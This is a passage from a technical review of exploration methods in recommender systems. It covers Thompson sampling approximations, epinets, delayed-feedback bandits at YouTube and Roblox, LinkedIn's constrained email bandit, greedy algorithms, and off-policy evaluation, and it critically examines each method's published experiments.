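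If the second explanation is right and users like fresh videos more than the old ranking reflected, a fixed bonus for new uploads might have produced much of the gain without any posterior. Adding random noise to every score might also have helped. The control group had neither, so the test shows that this form of exploration beat no exploration, but not that the uncertainty estimate was responsible. Separate experiments on the platform examined whether exploration widens the range of videos that find an audience.

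Su and colleagues checked whether the variance was high where it should be. Its rank correlation was −0.35 with a video's age and −0.26 with its popularity, so newer and less popular videos tended to have wider posteriors. The ensemble's correlations were both about −0.3. Rank correlations are useful evidence here because they don't depend on the choice of $\sigma^2$.

The formula's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.02 with how active a user had been, and the ensemble's correlation was also around zero. On average, the estimates were about as high for a regular viewer as for someone who had barely used the service. The formula measures how unusual a combination of features is among all past views, not how much information the system has about the person watching. Such a method can be good at trying out new videos and still do little to find out what a new user likes.

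The algorithm has two more weaknesses. The network's features change as it trains, so the running matrix adds together measurements made on different scales. The matrix also only grows, because nothing removes old views, so the variance for any fixed set of features can only fall, even if tastes have changed since the system collected the data.

#### A version in production at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses a method closely related to neural-linear to decide which marketing campaigns to show each member in their feed. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina et al., 2026) describes a model that estimates how much a campaign raises the chance that a member will buy or sign up for something. The system draws that estimate from a posterior over the last layer and passes it to a program that allocates campaigns within a budget. LinkedIn's team had also tried a Bayesian treatment of the weights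 offline, but chose the last-layer method for production because they could add it to a trained model without retraining.

LinkedIn's method, called a Laplace approximation, also weights each yes-or-no outcome by how much information it carries. In a logistic regression, the information from a past view with predicted probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 2%. Su and colleagues' formula weights every view equally and adjusts only through the constant $\sigma^2$. Setting $\sigma^2$ to 10 is correct where $p(1-p) = 0.1$, which means a completion rate of about 11% or 89%. For videos that half of viewers finish, it overstates the variance by a factor of 2.5.

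In an eight-week test, the new system raised LinkedIn's measure of long-term value by 7.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 14.1%. But it also replaced the old targeting model and the old rules for assigning campaigns, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from exploration. A simulation by Wei and colleagues isolates the effect of exploration better. They gave the models very little data on some of the options, to mimic a biased log. The exploring version earned less than the greedy version at first but overtook it after about 50 updates.

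### Epinet: a small network that takes a random input

An epinet replaces the matrix with a second, smaller network. Jeon and colleagues write the prediction for input $x$ as

$$f(x,z) = g(x) + \sigma^{L}(x,z) + \sigma^{P}(x,z),$$

where $g$ is an ordinary prediction network and $z$ is a list of five random numbers called the epistemic index. The other two terms make up the epinet. The first, $\sigma^L$, changes as the system trains. The second, $\sigma^P$, is a randomly initialised network that never changes, known as the prior network. Each value of $z$ gives a different prediction, and the spread over many values plays the part of the posterior.

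The fixed network $\sigma^P$ makes the initial predictions vary with $z$. The system is then trained to predict well for every value of $z$. Where it has plenty of data, $\sigma^L$ can only achieve this by learning to cancel the variation that $\sigma^P$ introduces. The predictions continue to vary where there is no data from which $\sigma^L$ could learn to do this. Nobody has proved that the variation shrinks at the rate Bayes' rule would give. Jeon and colleagues call the design "rather peculiar" and its extension to neural networks ad hoc, although it has worked well in practice.

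For each request, the system draws one $z$ and uses it to score every candidate video. This is closer to proper Thompson sampling than Su and colleagues' version, which draws a separate score for each video. If ten new videos are nearly identical, a shared draw makes their scores rise or fall together, and those scores land in the top tenth of the posterior in about 10% of requests. With separate draws, at least one of the ten scores that high in about 65% of requests, so the group can get more than its share of exploration.

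#### Tests on logged data

Before the Facebook test, Zhu and Van Roy compared epinets with other methods on a log from Microsoft's news service. Each algorithm started with no data and chose among articles that the site had shown together, so the log recorded whether the user had clicked on the chosen article. Zhu and Van Roy also designed a model, Epistemic Neural Recommendation (ENR), which gives the epinet separate summaries of the user, the article and the match between them. All methods in the table except the last use the same base network.

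| Method | Time per choice | Training time | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.8 ms | 0.13 s | 18.2% |
| UCB on the last layer | 6.2 ms | 0.15 s | 20.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.8 ms | 0.93 s | 20.9% |
| Epinet | 1.2 ms | 0.16 s | 21.9% |
| ENR | 0.95 ms | 0.18 s | 22.8% |

A greedy version of the base network got 18.1%, compared with the epinet's 21.9%. This is the most direct evidence for the method, because only the exploration differs. ENR's further gain came from a better description of users and articles. ENR reached a 20% click rate after 62,000 interactions, compared with 142,000 for the best method without an epinet.

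These results probably overstate the benefit of exploration, since an algorithm that begins with no data has the most to learn. A large platform has years of logs and lacks data mainly on new videos and new users. The long UCB runtime may also overstate how much computation last-layer methods need in production, where engineers can invert the matrix once per training run.

#### Five days on Facebook Reels

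An epinet should help most with new videos on a large platform, and Jeon and colleagues measured the results of their Reels test on videos that had reached fewer than 10,000 people. Overall, these videos received 17% more impressions in the epinet arm, and the increase was largest among those that few people had seen. Likes per impression rose most for the least-seen videos, and users finished the video in a larger share of impressions.

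The weakest gain was in watch score, the yes-or-no measure of whether someone watched for long enough. This was the only label Jeon and colleagues used to train the epinet. Exploration sacrifices some immediate reward, which could explain the small gain in watch score. But the improvement in likes is hard to credit to the uncertainty estimate, because the epinet did not model uncertainty about likes.

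Some or all of the gain could also have come from the ordinary network $g$ that the epinet is attached to, if $g$ was a better predictor than the control group's system. That system ranked videos by a simple match between user features and video features, and had neither $g$ nor the epinet. A third group with $z$ fixed at zero would have separated the effect of $g$ from that of the epinet, because the epinet multiplies its output by $z$ and so contributes nothing when $z$ is zero.

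The two arms also trained on a shared pool of data, very little of which came from the epinet. Jeon and colleagues argue that this did limited harm because the users' features differed enough between arms. Even if they are right, the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would behave if it supplied most of its own training data.

### Training a network to imitate a Thompson sampler

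The methods above simplify the posterior until a server can draw from it in the time a page takes to load. The alternative is to do the expensive calculation beforehand. Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy (2026) published the final version of *Distilled Thompson Sampling* six years after the first. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Update the posterior offline with the latest batch of data, using as elaborate a model as the servers can handle.
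2. Simulate Thompson sampling for a large number of logged contexts and record which arm it picks.
3. Train a small network to predict those picks.
4. When a request comes in, run the small network once and draw an arm from the probabilities it outputs.

Steps 2 and 3 require no new user responses, only contexts, which are descriptions of situations in which users might respond. Large platforms have hundreds of millions of these. Namkoong and colleagues proved that imitation adds regret of at most $T/\sqrt{N}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of policy updates and $N$ is the number of contexts. For 300 updates and 300 million contexts, $T/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.017. The small network also gives the exact probability of each choice, which an engineer can log as the propensity and later use to evaluate other policies.

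In the 2023 manuscript, Namkoong and colleagues measured how much time imitation saved on a task with seven arms. Neural-linear Thompson sampling took 1.93 milliseconds per decision, and its imitation took 0.17. Imitating an ensemble saved much less, reducing the time from 0.24 to 0.18 milliseconds, because an ensemble already needs only one pass through one network.

Meta uses the method to make millions of decisions a day about how far to compress videos uploaded from phones. The arms are video qualities. Higher quality looks better but makes the upload more likely to fail. The system doesn't choose what anyone watches. In randomised trials against Meta's earlier upload rules, watch time rose by 1.1% in the Facebook feed on iPhones, 0.77% in the Android feed and 0.45% on Instagram Stories.

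Compression is a much easier problem than recommendation because the seven options stay the same from day to day and whether an upload succeeds is clear within minutes. The small network in these experiments has one output for each arm, which would not work for a catalogue that gains thousands of new videos every hour, though Namkoong and colleagues list ranking as a possible application. A network trained to imitate a posterior will also reproduce any faults in that posterior.

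### Putting uncertainty into retrieval

A posterior in the ranking model can't help a video that the retrieval stage never selects. Random scores are also hardest to draw during retrieval, because that stage has to search millions of items without scoring each one. The usual approach represents every user and item as a point in space and uses a prebuilt index to find the items that best match the user.

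Jeunen (2026), in *Distributional Approximate Nearest Neighbour Search for Uncertainty-Aware Retrieval*, puts the randomness into the index. In his method, which he calls DINOSAUR, each item appears several times. One copy sits at the estimated position and the others at random positions around it. The scatter for an item with $n$ recorded interactions is

$$\frac{0.1}{(1+n)^{0.25}},$$

so little-known items spread out and have more chances to match a user. The search software stays the same, but the index gets larger. Jeunen suggests saving memory by storing a single copy of the most popular items.

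He tested this offline on 32 million film ratings, hiding one film per user and checking whether retrieval found it. When the system nominated 1,000 films per user and stored five copies of each, the share of the catalogue that reached at least one user rose from 23.5% to 63.0%. The system still found the hidden film 90.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% before. Among the least popular fifth of films, coverage went from zero to 82%.

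The benefit vanished in shorter lists. With 100 nominations per user, coverage fell from 11.4% to 10.6%. The obscure films entered near the bottom of the long list, and a ranking model that used point estimates would probably leave them there. A company would need to account for uncertainty in both nomination and ranking to show users many of these films.

The formula for the scatter also differs greatly from a posterior. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so 10,000 times as much data makes it 100 times smaller. With Jeunen's exponent of 0.25, the same increase makes the scatter only 10 times smaller. He describes the formula as a proxy for a posterior and proposes learned estimates as future work.

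### What is left when an engineer sets the scale

Jeunen chose his scale by hand, and Su and colleagues set theirs by matching five models. Hand-tuning is common because the raw numbers depend on choices that have nothing to do with users. For the last-layer formula, the dependence is exact. If the network has $F$ features and $N$ training examples, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\phi_i^\top\right) = \frac{F}{N}.$$

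The typical standard deviation is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{F/N}$. Guo and Zhu derived the same relationship with a longer derivation and found that it roughly held in industrial data for layers of 32 to 1,024 features. Widening the last layer from 128 to 512 features doubles the system's estimated uncertainty about its videos, even if the number of observations stays the same.

Because the uncertainty depends on $N$, the best value of $\alpha$ can change as training data accumulates. Guo and Zhu use a UCB rule that adds $\alpha$ times the uncertainty to each score, and they wanted to know how often to adjust $\alpha$. In their example, a model starts with 200,000 training examples and gains 20,000 a day. They expect its uncertainty to fall from 0.09 to 0.004 in two months and to 0.001 in a year. Their own formula gives about 0.034 and 0.015 instead, so a team that relied on the published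 forecast would raise $\alpha$ far too much.

Mistakes of this size change what people see. Suppose a familiar video has a score of 0 on the logit scale, with almost no uncertainty, and a new one has a score of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Thompson sampling ranks the new video higher in 27% of requests. If the engineer halves the standard deviation without any new evidence about the video, that falls to 12%, and if she doubles it, that rises to 38%.

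With a different scale, the system still assigns more uncertainty to the video with fewer relevant views, and in the last-layer formula the uncertainty still shrinks as views accumulate. That is enough to direct exploration towards unfamiliar items, which epsilon-greedy cannot do. But the system no longer picks each option with the probability that the option is best, which is the property that justifies Thompson sampling. The 27% is now a setting, much like $\alpha$ in UCB, and the regret theorem for an exact posterior no longer applies.

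Narrowing an approximate posterior need not make the recommendations worse. Chapelle and Li got their best result in 2011 by halving the posterior's width. But an engineer who picks the width that performs best in a two-week test will tend to pick a narrow one, because exploring makes recommendations worse immediately and much of its benefit comes later.

A team could check whether its scale is right by taking a random sample of new videos and, after each has 20 views, recording an 80% range for its completion rate. It would then keep showing all of the videos to a random set of users until the true rates are clear. About 80% of the rates should fall within their ranges. If only half do, the posterior is too narrow. Su and colleagues compared their uncertainty with an ensemble's, and Jeon and colleagues compared engagement between the two arms, but neither group reports a check like this.

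In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose a method that makes such checks more natural by treating uncertainty as the result of missing responses instead of unknown weights. For a video with 20 views, a generative model trained on past data would fill in the responses of the next thousand viewers, and the system would act as if those responses were real. Each repetition gives a different completion rate, and the spread of those rates takes the place of the posterior. The quality of the uncertainty estimates then depends on how well the model predicts sequences of responses, which engineers can test on old videos before any user sees a recommendation.

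## Controlling exploration when updates are late and items are new

Even a well-calibrated posterior goes out of date between updates. A textbook bandit algorithm picks one option, observes the response and updates before the next user arrives. In production, engineers log responses, process them in batches and refresh the model minutes, hours or days later, and some rewards take weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, new items appear with no data and old ones expire. The system often has to fill a whole screen before it gets feedback on any part of it, and other teams limit what the system may show.

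### How much a delay costs

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) measures how delay affects a YouTube bandit system that tries out recently uploaded videos. The system groups users into clusters with similar tastes, links each cluster to videos that seem likely to suit it, and scores the links with a simplified LinUCB. A user's response typically took 45 minutes to affect the system's later choices. When engineers added 20 minutes to this delay, the total reward from explored videos fell by 11.8%, and when they added 40 minutes, it fell by 22.8%. The click rate fell less, by 2.8% and 4.4%.

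When feedback is delayed longer, the system keeps showing weak videos for longer. A video with no views gets an infinite confidence bonus, so it ranks first. Because UCB is deterministic, users with similar tastes could all get the same untested video until the first responses come in. Yi and colleagues therefore have the system choose at random among the five highest-scoring videos. They also limit exploration to at most 2% of traffic and to one fixed position on the page. For everyone else, videos that do well in these trials become ordinary candidates for the ranking model.

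A small exploration budget has to cover many items. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) defines the difficult case as many items arriving each round and each staying available for only a few rounds. Suppose a million new videos share 100 million exploratory views. Each gets 100 views, and at a click rate of 5% the standard error is 2.2 points, so the system can't reliably tell a 5% video from a 7% one. YouTube reduces the problem by filtering out videos below a quality threshold and testing the rest only on promising clusters. Even so, Yi and colleagues had to double exploration traffic from 1% to 2% when they enlarged the set of videos and clusters.

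### One weak thumbnail and a uniform prior

Roblox, a platform for user-made games, has a smaller version of the same problem. Developers can upload up to five thumbnails for a game, and Roblox uses Thompson sampling to choose which one people see. It measures success by the qualified play-through rate, which is qualified plays divided by impressions from home page recommendations. A play qualifies if it lasts longer than a set time.

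Zhao and colleagues write that systems like this often update every two to eight hours, and that Roblox's data arrive three to seven hours late. According to Roblox's *Get your thumbnails ready for thumbnail personalization*, the algorithm shifts traffic every hour. Given the data delay, even an hourly shift would depend on responses from several hours earlier.

Suppose a game's best thumbnail has a well-established success rate of 9% and the developer adds a new one. Under the uniform prior, the new thumbnail's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it beats 9% about 91% of the time. This continues until the next update, however users respond. If the batch has 10,000 views and the new thumbnail's true success rate is 1%, the expected loss is

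$$10{,}000 \times 0.91 \times (0.09 - 0.01) \approx 730 \text{ successes}.$$

Zhao and colleagues simulated this situation with ten batches of 10,000 views. Five thumbnails had success rates from 5% to 9%, and a sixth, with a rate of 1%, was added at the fifth batch. The uniform prior produced 8,034 successes, compared with 8,798 for the best version of their method. One bad batch accounts for nearly all of that gap. By the end of that batch, the weak thumbnail has roughly 91 successes in 9,100 views, and the system almost never chooses it again.

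The delay contributed as much to the loss as the prior did. If the system had updated after every view, the weak thumbnail would have received only about 70 of the 10,000 views, assuming all 70 failed, and the loss would have been about six successes.

A much simpler rule came close to the new method. It showed the new thumbnail on 3% of views for one batch and then switched to ordinary Thompson sampling. This rule produced 8,762 successes, which differed from the new method's total by less than the margin of error. Caution also had an advantage in the simulation because Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the new thumbnail weak. If the new thumbnail's true success rate had been 12%, the uniform prior would have gained about 270 successes in the first batch, while a prior that gave the new thumbnail 1% of views would have gained three.

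### Choosing the new item's chance of winning

Zhao and colleagues start from the share of draws a new thumbnail should win, $\varepsilon$, and work back to a prior that produces it. Let the current best thumbnail have a success rate of $\hat p$ over $n$ views. The new one gets a Beta prior with mean $q$ and the weight of $nr$ imaginary views, where $r$ is a constant that the engineer sets. To keep the comparison fair, they add the same prior to the current best thumbnail's data. When $n$ is large, the two draws are approximately normal:

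$$X \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(q,\; \frac{q(1-q)}{nr}\right), \qquad Y \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\; \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n(1+r)}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{\hat p + rq}{1+r}.$$

The new thumbnail wins when $X - Y$ is positive. This difference is also approximately normal, with mean $q - \mu$ and a variance $s^2$ equal to the sum of the two variances. The chance of a win is therefore $\Phi((q-\mu)/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

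$$\frac{q-\mu}{s} = \Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon).$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $q$. For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, the smaller solution is the right one because it puts the new thumbnail's mean below $\hat p$.

If the current thumbnail has a 9% success rate over 10,000 views, $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$ give a new thumbnail a prior mean $q$ of about 7.7%, with the weight of 1,000 views. It then gets about 1,000 views in the next batch of 10,000. If its true rate is 1%, its posterior mean drops to 4.4% and it almost never wins again. If its true rate is 12%, the mean rises to 9.9% and it wins about 90% of draws in the following batch. Compared with the uniform prior, this delays a good thumbnail by one batch and reduces the clicks lost to a bad one to about a ninth.

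This prior controls risk and doesn't describe what Roblox knows about new thumbnails. About 72% of them won in the company's live test, so a prior based on that record would give a typical new thumbnail far more than 10% of views.

### What the live test compared

Roblox ran the method for 20 days. It assigned whole games to the test groups, because all users of a game contribute to the same training data.

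| | Old system | New prior, 3% | New prior, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in qualified play-through rate | Baseline | +0.20% (p = 0.034) | +0.19% (p = 0.016) |
| Impressions that went to a losing thumbnail | 64.1% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| New thumbnails that became the winner | Not given | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Zhao and colleagues call the impressions in the second row "regretted", and the 10% version cut them by 21%. The old system's second fault was that it discarded all existing data whenever a developer added a thumbnail and restarted every thumbnail from the uniform prior. Roblox's *Thumbnail personalization now remembers your existing winning thumbnails* confirms that each new test used to split traffic evenly.

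The live test therefore didn't repeat the simulation's comparison. With one old and one new thumbnail, the old system gave each about half the views, whereas the simulated uniform prior gave the new one 91%. Some or all of the improvement may have come from keeping the old data. To separate the two changes, Roblox would have needed another group that kept the data and used a simpler rule for new thumbnails.

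Showing a losing thumbnail also did much less harm than in the simulation. If both measures cover the same impressions, moving 13.5% of them to the winner raised the play-through rate by only 0.19%, which implies that the average losing thumbnail was about 1.4% worse than the winner. In the simulation, it was 89% worse. Individual thumbnails can still be much worse than the average. In a reply to the announcement, one developer said that a bad thumbnail could ruin a game's figures for the day because the results take so long to appear.

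Roblox launched the 10% version, although the 3% version had found just as many winners. The higher rate identified a winner faster. Developers also watch the traffic on a dashboard, where 3% was barely visible and could look as if their new thumbnail was getting too little exposure.

### Exploring within other teams' limits

LinkedIn's email marketing system has more formal limits. *BanditLP* (Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system decides each week which campaigns to send to which members. Consumer products tend to bring in more sales sooner, so an algorithm left to maximise results could crowd out campaigns for the company's business products. Too many emails also make people unsubscribe.

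The system first draws two rates for each member $u$ and campaign $i$ from approximate posteriors: a conversion rate $\tilde c_{ui}$, the chance that the email leads to a sale or sign-up, and an unsubscribe rate $\tilde d_{ui}$. A separate model supplies a single estimate $v_{ui}$ of what a conversion would be worth in the long run. A linear program, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, then chooses the probability $x_{ui}$ of sending each email:

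$$\max_x \sum_{u,i} x_{ui}\,\tilde c_{ui}\,v_{ui} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u,i} x_{ui}\,\tilde d_{ui} \le C_{\text{unsub}}, \quad \sum_i x_{ui} \le C_{\text{cap}} \text{ for each } u.$$

Two further constraints guarantee a minimum number of emails for business products and for consumer products. The program can have tens of billions of variables, and LinkedIn built its own software to solve it.

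These limits make exploration harder to control. Doubling the width of the posterior doesn't double the number of emails that change, because the limits may block many of the changes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure exploration by its effect on decisions, comparing the top choices with and without random draws. Before launch, they look for a posterior width that keeps the overlap above a chosen minimum.

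They also had to correct the predicted probabilities, since the program treats them as real rates. They first fitted the correction to the random draws, which flattened the draws and suppressed exploration. They now fit it to the ordinary predictions and then apply it to the draws.

The unsubscribe limit applies to the drawn rates, so the program can underestimate unsubscribes by picking campaigns with low draws. If two campaigns both have a true rate of 0.2% but draws of 0.1% and 0.3%, the program will tend to pick the first and count only 0.1% against the limit. This mattered little in a simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, where unsubscribes stayed within 2% of the level without exploration.

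In the seven-week live test, both groups used the same prediction models and the same linear program. Only the random draws differed, and each system learned only from its own group. The test therefore isolates the effect of exploration, which the Roblox test did not. Exploration raised revenue by 3.08% (95% interval 0.17% to 5.99%) and cut the unsubscribe rate by 1.51% (interval 0.72% to 2.25%). The conversion rate didn't change.

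Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between short-term and long-term gains. That is possible, but the conversion rate shows no short-term loss. The evidence on revenue is weaker than the evidence that unsubscribes fell, because the revenue interval almost reaches zero and a few large purchases can move revenue a lot.

### Ten questions a day and no repeats

Other systems must choose several items before they get feedback on any of them. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a 25-day quiz at a German university. Each player got ten questions a day from a catalogue of 1,347 and never saw the same question twice. The system counted a correct answer as a success and processed each day's answers in one batch.

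Their algorithm, CohortMix-TS, gets its priors from 859 people who had answered questions from the same catalogue in an earlier round. It sorts the questions into five groups, which serve as the arms, and the earlier players into 23 types. It uses a new player's faculty to infer which types they might belong to, then sets the starting posterior for each group of questions from the answers given by players of those types. Unlike Roblox's prior, this one estimates how a newcomer will do. It has the weight of ten answers, so the player's own results soon outweigh it.

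For each place in the quiz, the algorithm draws a success rate for every group and divides it by a penalty. The penalty grows as the group fills more of that day's quiz or as the player runs out of unseen questions from that group. For instance, if two of the day's questions already come from a group, the algorithm at least halves that group's next draw. This saves some of a player's best questions for later days.

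In a simulation based on real answers, using earlier players' data instead of uniform priors saved about two correct answers per player over 250 questions. Lebedeva and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 713 registered participants, assigning 356 to questions chosen by the algorithm and 357 to random questions. Only 385 participants started a quiz.

The trial's main outcome was the change in each player's share of correct answers from the early part to the late part. Among 52 players from the largest faculty groups who had answered enough questions in both periods, the algorithm's group improved by 6.2 percentage points more than the control group (p = 0.043). In two wider sets of 93 and 96 players, the difference was about 3.4 points and not statistically significant. Participation didn't differ detectably either, with 53.1% of the algorithm's group and 54.9% of the control group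 starting at least one quiz.

The trial provides little evidence that the method works outside simulations. The 52 players are 7% of those registered, and the researchers selected them partly by how much they played after the trial had begun. The reward also favours easy questions, so a rise in correct answers needn't mean that the questions suited the players better.

### The case for leaving exploration to chance

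All these methods limit exploration, and some researchers argue that many systems need no deliberate exploration at all. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy rule can achieve the best possible growth rate of regret when there are two arms, rewards are linear in the user's features, and users vary enough. If $X$ is a random user's list of features, their condition is that for every direction $v$,

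$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top v \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0 > 0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. A greedy rule divides users into those who get one arm and those who get the other. The condition requires users on either side of any such line to still vary in every feature. Suppose a site shows a sports story only to people it expects to like it. If those people differ enough in age, location and reading habits, their responses reveal how each feature affects interest in the story. The users' variety does the work of random picks. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens the result by showing that, under similar conditions, greedy nearly matches the best regret rate of any algorithm on the same problem.

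An engineer can't always know in advance whether users vary enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploration, tests whether its estimates are converging fast enough, and switches to a standard bandit algorithm if they are not.

Experiments also support this. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems by telling the algorithm only whether the label it picked was right. On 330 of these datasets, with most settings fixed in advance, the best method was related to UCB. It had only seven more significant wins than losses against greedy, and greedy had 54 more wins than losses against epsilon-greedy. The ranking depended on details, though. When they coded an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, instead of 0 and −1, the best method's margin over greedy rose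 from 7 to 64.

This argument is weakest for new items. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when greedy fails for any finite set of possible reward functions. Greedy can get stuck permanently on a worse option when there is a "decoy", a false reward function that ranks that option best and correctly predicts its results. For example, a new video may have a true click rate of 8%, but a few unlucky views could lower its estimate to 3%, below an established video's 5%. Greedy then keeps showing the established video, which keeps getting 5% as predicted, so the new video gets no more views that could correct its estimate.

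The trap disappears if the system can infer the new video's appeal from data on other videos. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the greedy algorithm seems to need both varied users and a reward model with a limited set of shared parameters. YouTube's engineers gave each video its own parameters because they found that a video's identity captured the finest differences between items. If they are right, part of a new video's appeal remains unknown until people see it.

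The positive results for greedy also come from stable settings. Bastani and colleagues' main theorem assumes two permanent arms, and Bietti and colleagues name the lack of changing data as a key limitation of their study. Greedy is therefore reasonable for a short, stable list of options, such as Target's 18 carousels, but risky for a service with thousands of uploads an hour. Not every such service needs an elaborate posterior. Guaranteeing each new item a set number of trial views would avoid many of the worst mistakes, as the simple rule in the Roblox simulation did.

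Giving up random picks also makes later offline tests less reliable. Bietti and colleagues found that logs from epsilon-greedy gave much better estimates than logs from greedy of how a different policy would have performed.

### Who bears the cost

Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration burdens the current user while most of the benefit goes to future users, which some may consider unfair. The objection is strongest in medicine, where Bastani and colleagues note that it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that looks best. A dull video does a viewer much less harm. But on a service with billions of users, these small harms add up, and any long-term gains may go to people other than those harmed.

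A system's design affects who bears this burden. YouTube frequently reshuffles the users in its exploration traffic, so no fixed group has to try out new videos for everyone else. If it reshuffled the 2% every day, a regular user would be in that group about once every fifty days. LinUCB, by contrast, may give more experimental recommendations to people with unusual tastes, because its bonus is larger for them. These people may also have the most to gain from what the system learns.

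Without exploration, creators of new items can't get the views they need to show that their work is good, and users with unusual tastes keep getting recommendations that suit the majority.

Companies can also limit the harm a bad pick does. YouTube filters videos for safety and quality before testing them, and LinkedIn counts likely unsubscribes against a fixed limit. A reward based only on clicks doesn't limit this harm, because scrolling past a boring video and scrolling past an upsetting one both count as 0.

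## Measuring whether exploration pays

The benefits of exploration are harder to measure than the losses it causes, because the benefits come later and can go to people outside the experiment. Old logs are the easiest place to look for evidence.

### Estimating a new policy from an old log

Suppose a site showed item B on a random 10% of 1,000 logged views and got 8 clicks on it. The team wants to know how B would do if the site always showed it. Inverse propensity weighting, which Spotify used for its Home page, divides each logged reward by its propensity, the probability that the site would show that item, which is 0.1 for B. Each click on B therefore counts as 10, and the estimate is 80 clicks per 1,000 views, or 8%.

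For any new policy $\pi$, the estimate from $n$ logged views is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $x_i$ is the context, $a_i$ is the item shown and $r_i$ is the reward. For the policy "always show B", the ratio is 10 when the log shows B and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if the recorded propensities are correct and the old policy had some chance of showing every item the new one might pick.

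It is also noisy. With a click rate $p$ and a propensity $q$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p/q - p^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08/0.1 - 0.08^2}{1000}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% range therefore runs from about 2.5% to 13.5%, which is too wide to distinguish B from an item with a 5% click rate. If the site had shown B on all 1,000 views, the standard error would have been 0.9 percentage points. The log would have to contain nearly 11,000 views to give the same standard error.

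Engineers can reduce the noise by capping the weights, but *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) warns that this almost surely introduces bias. With a cap of 5, the standard error in the example falls to 1.4 points, but the estimate falls to 4%.

A doubly robust estimate avoids that bias by using the log to correct a model's prediction. If the model predicts a 7% click rate for B, the 100 views should have produced 7 clicks. They produced 8. Weighting the extra click by 10 adds 10 clicks per 1,000 views, or 1 percentage point, which brings the estimate to 8%. The standard error falls only slightly, to 2.7 points, because no model can remove the chance variation in a hundred people's clicks. The method helps more when a model can predict much of the variation in rewards.

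### Replaying a log to an algorithm that learns

The formula above estimates the value of a fixed policy. A bandit algorithm changes as it learns, so its thousandth choice depends on the responses to the first 999. Replay, the method used in Yahoo's test of LinUCB, accounts for this by running the algorithm through the log one event at a time. If the algorithm's pick matches the logged one, it receives the recorded reward and updates. Otherwise, the event is skipped.

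Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proved that replay gives unbiased results under suitable conditions, chiefly that the site had picked the logged items at random. Their paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, is a companion to the LinUCB study. It also compares replay with live tests of several algorithms on the Yahoo front page and finds replay accurate.

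The drawback of replay is that it keeps only about one event in $K$ if the site picked uniformly among $K$ items. *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (2021) justifies using replay on the Yahoo data on the grounds that the pool never held more than 50 articles. Even with 50 articles, replay would keep only about 20,000 of a million events.

Discarding events also distorts time. News stories stay active for between a few hours and two days, and their click rates fall as they age. If replay keeps one event in 50, an algorithm gets about as much feedback from a replayed day as from half an hour of live traffic. An algorithm that needs a lot of data to learn individual tastes therefore looks worse in replay than it would in live use. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this effect time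 acceleration and suggests that it explains why a UCB-like algorithm that ignored the user won a competition scored by replay on Yahoo data.

### Why logs fail for millions of items

A site that picked at random from a million items would show B about once in a million views. It would need 100 million random views to estimate B's click rate as precisely as the 1,000 views in the example did. Evaluating a personalised policy that picks one item per visitor would take just as many, because its pick would match the log only once in a million views. The problem is worse for whole pages, because there are 970,200 ways to fill three places in order from just 100 candidates.

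A large company's logs cover the items its old system favoured, because no large company would show people random items from its whole catalogue. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns of substantial bias when logs cover only a small fraction of the options. If a new policy would pick never-shown videos half the time, those picks add nothing to the estimate of its clicks, as if nobody would click on them. Exploration is supposed to find these videos. A team can fill the gap with a model's predictions, but these are poor for rarely shown videos, which is the reason for exploring.

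Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, conclude that such estimates cannot generally replace A/B tests. They work at the advertising company Criteo, and they use propensities to make live tests more precise instead. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, does the same. When both systems would show a visitor the same item, the visitor's response adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. With an even split of traffic, Jeunen multiplies each reward (after subtracting a baseline) by

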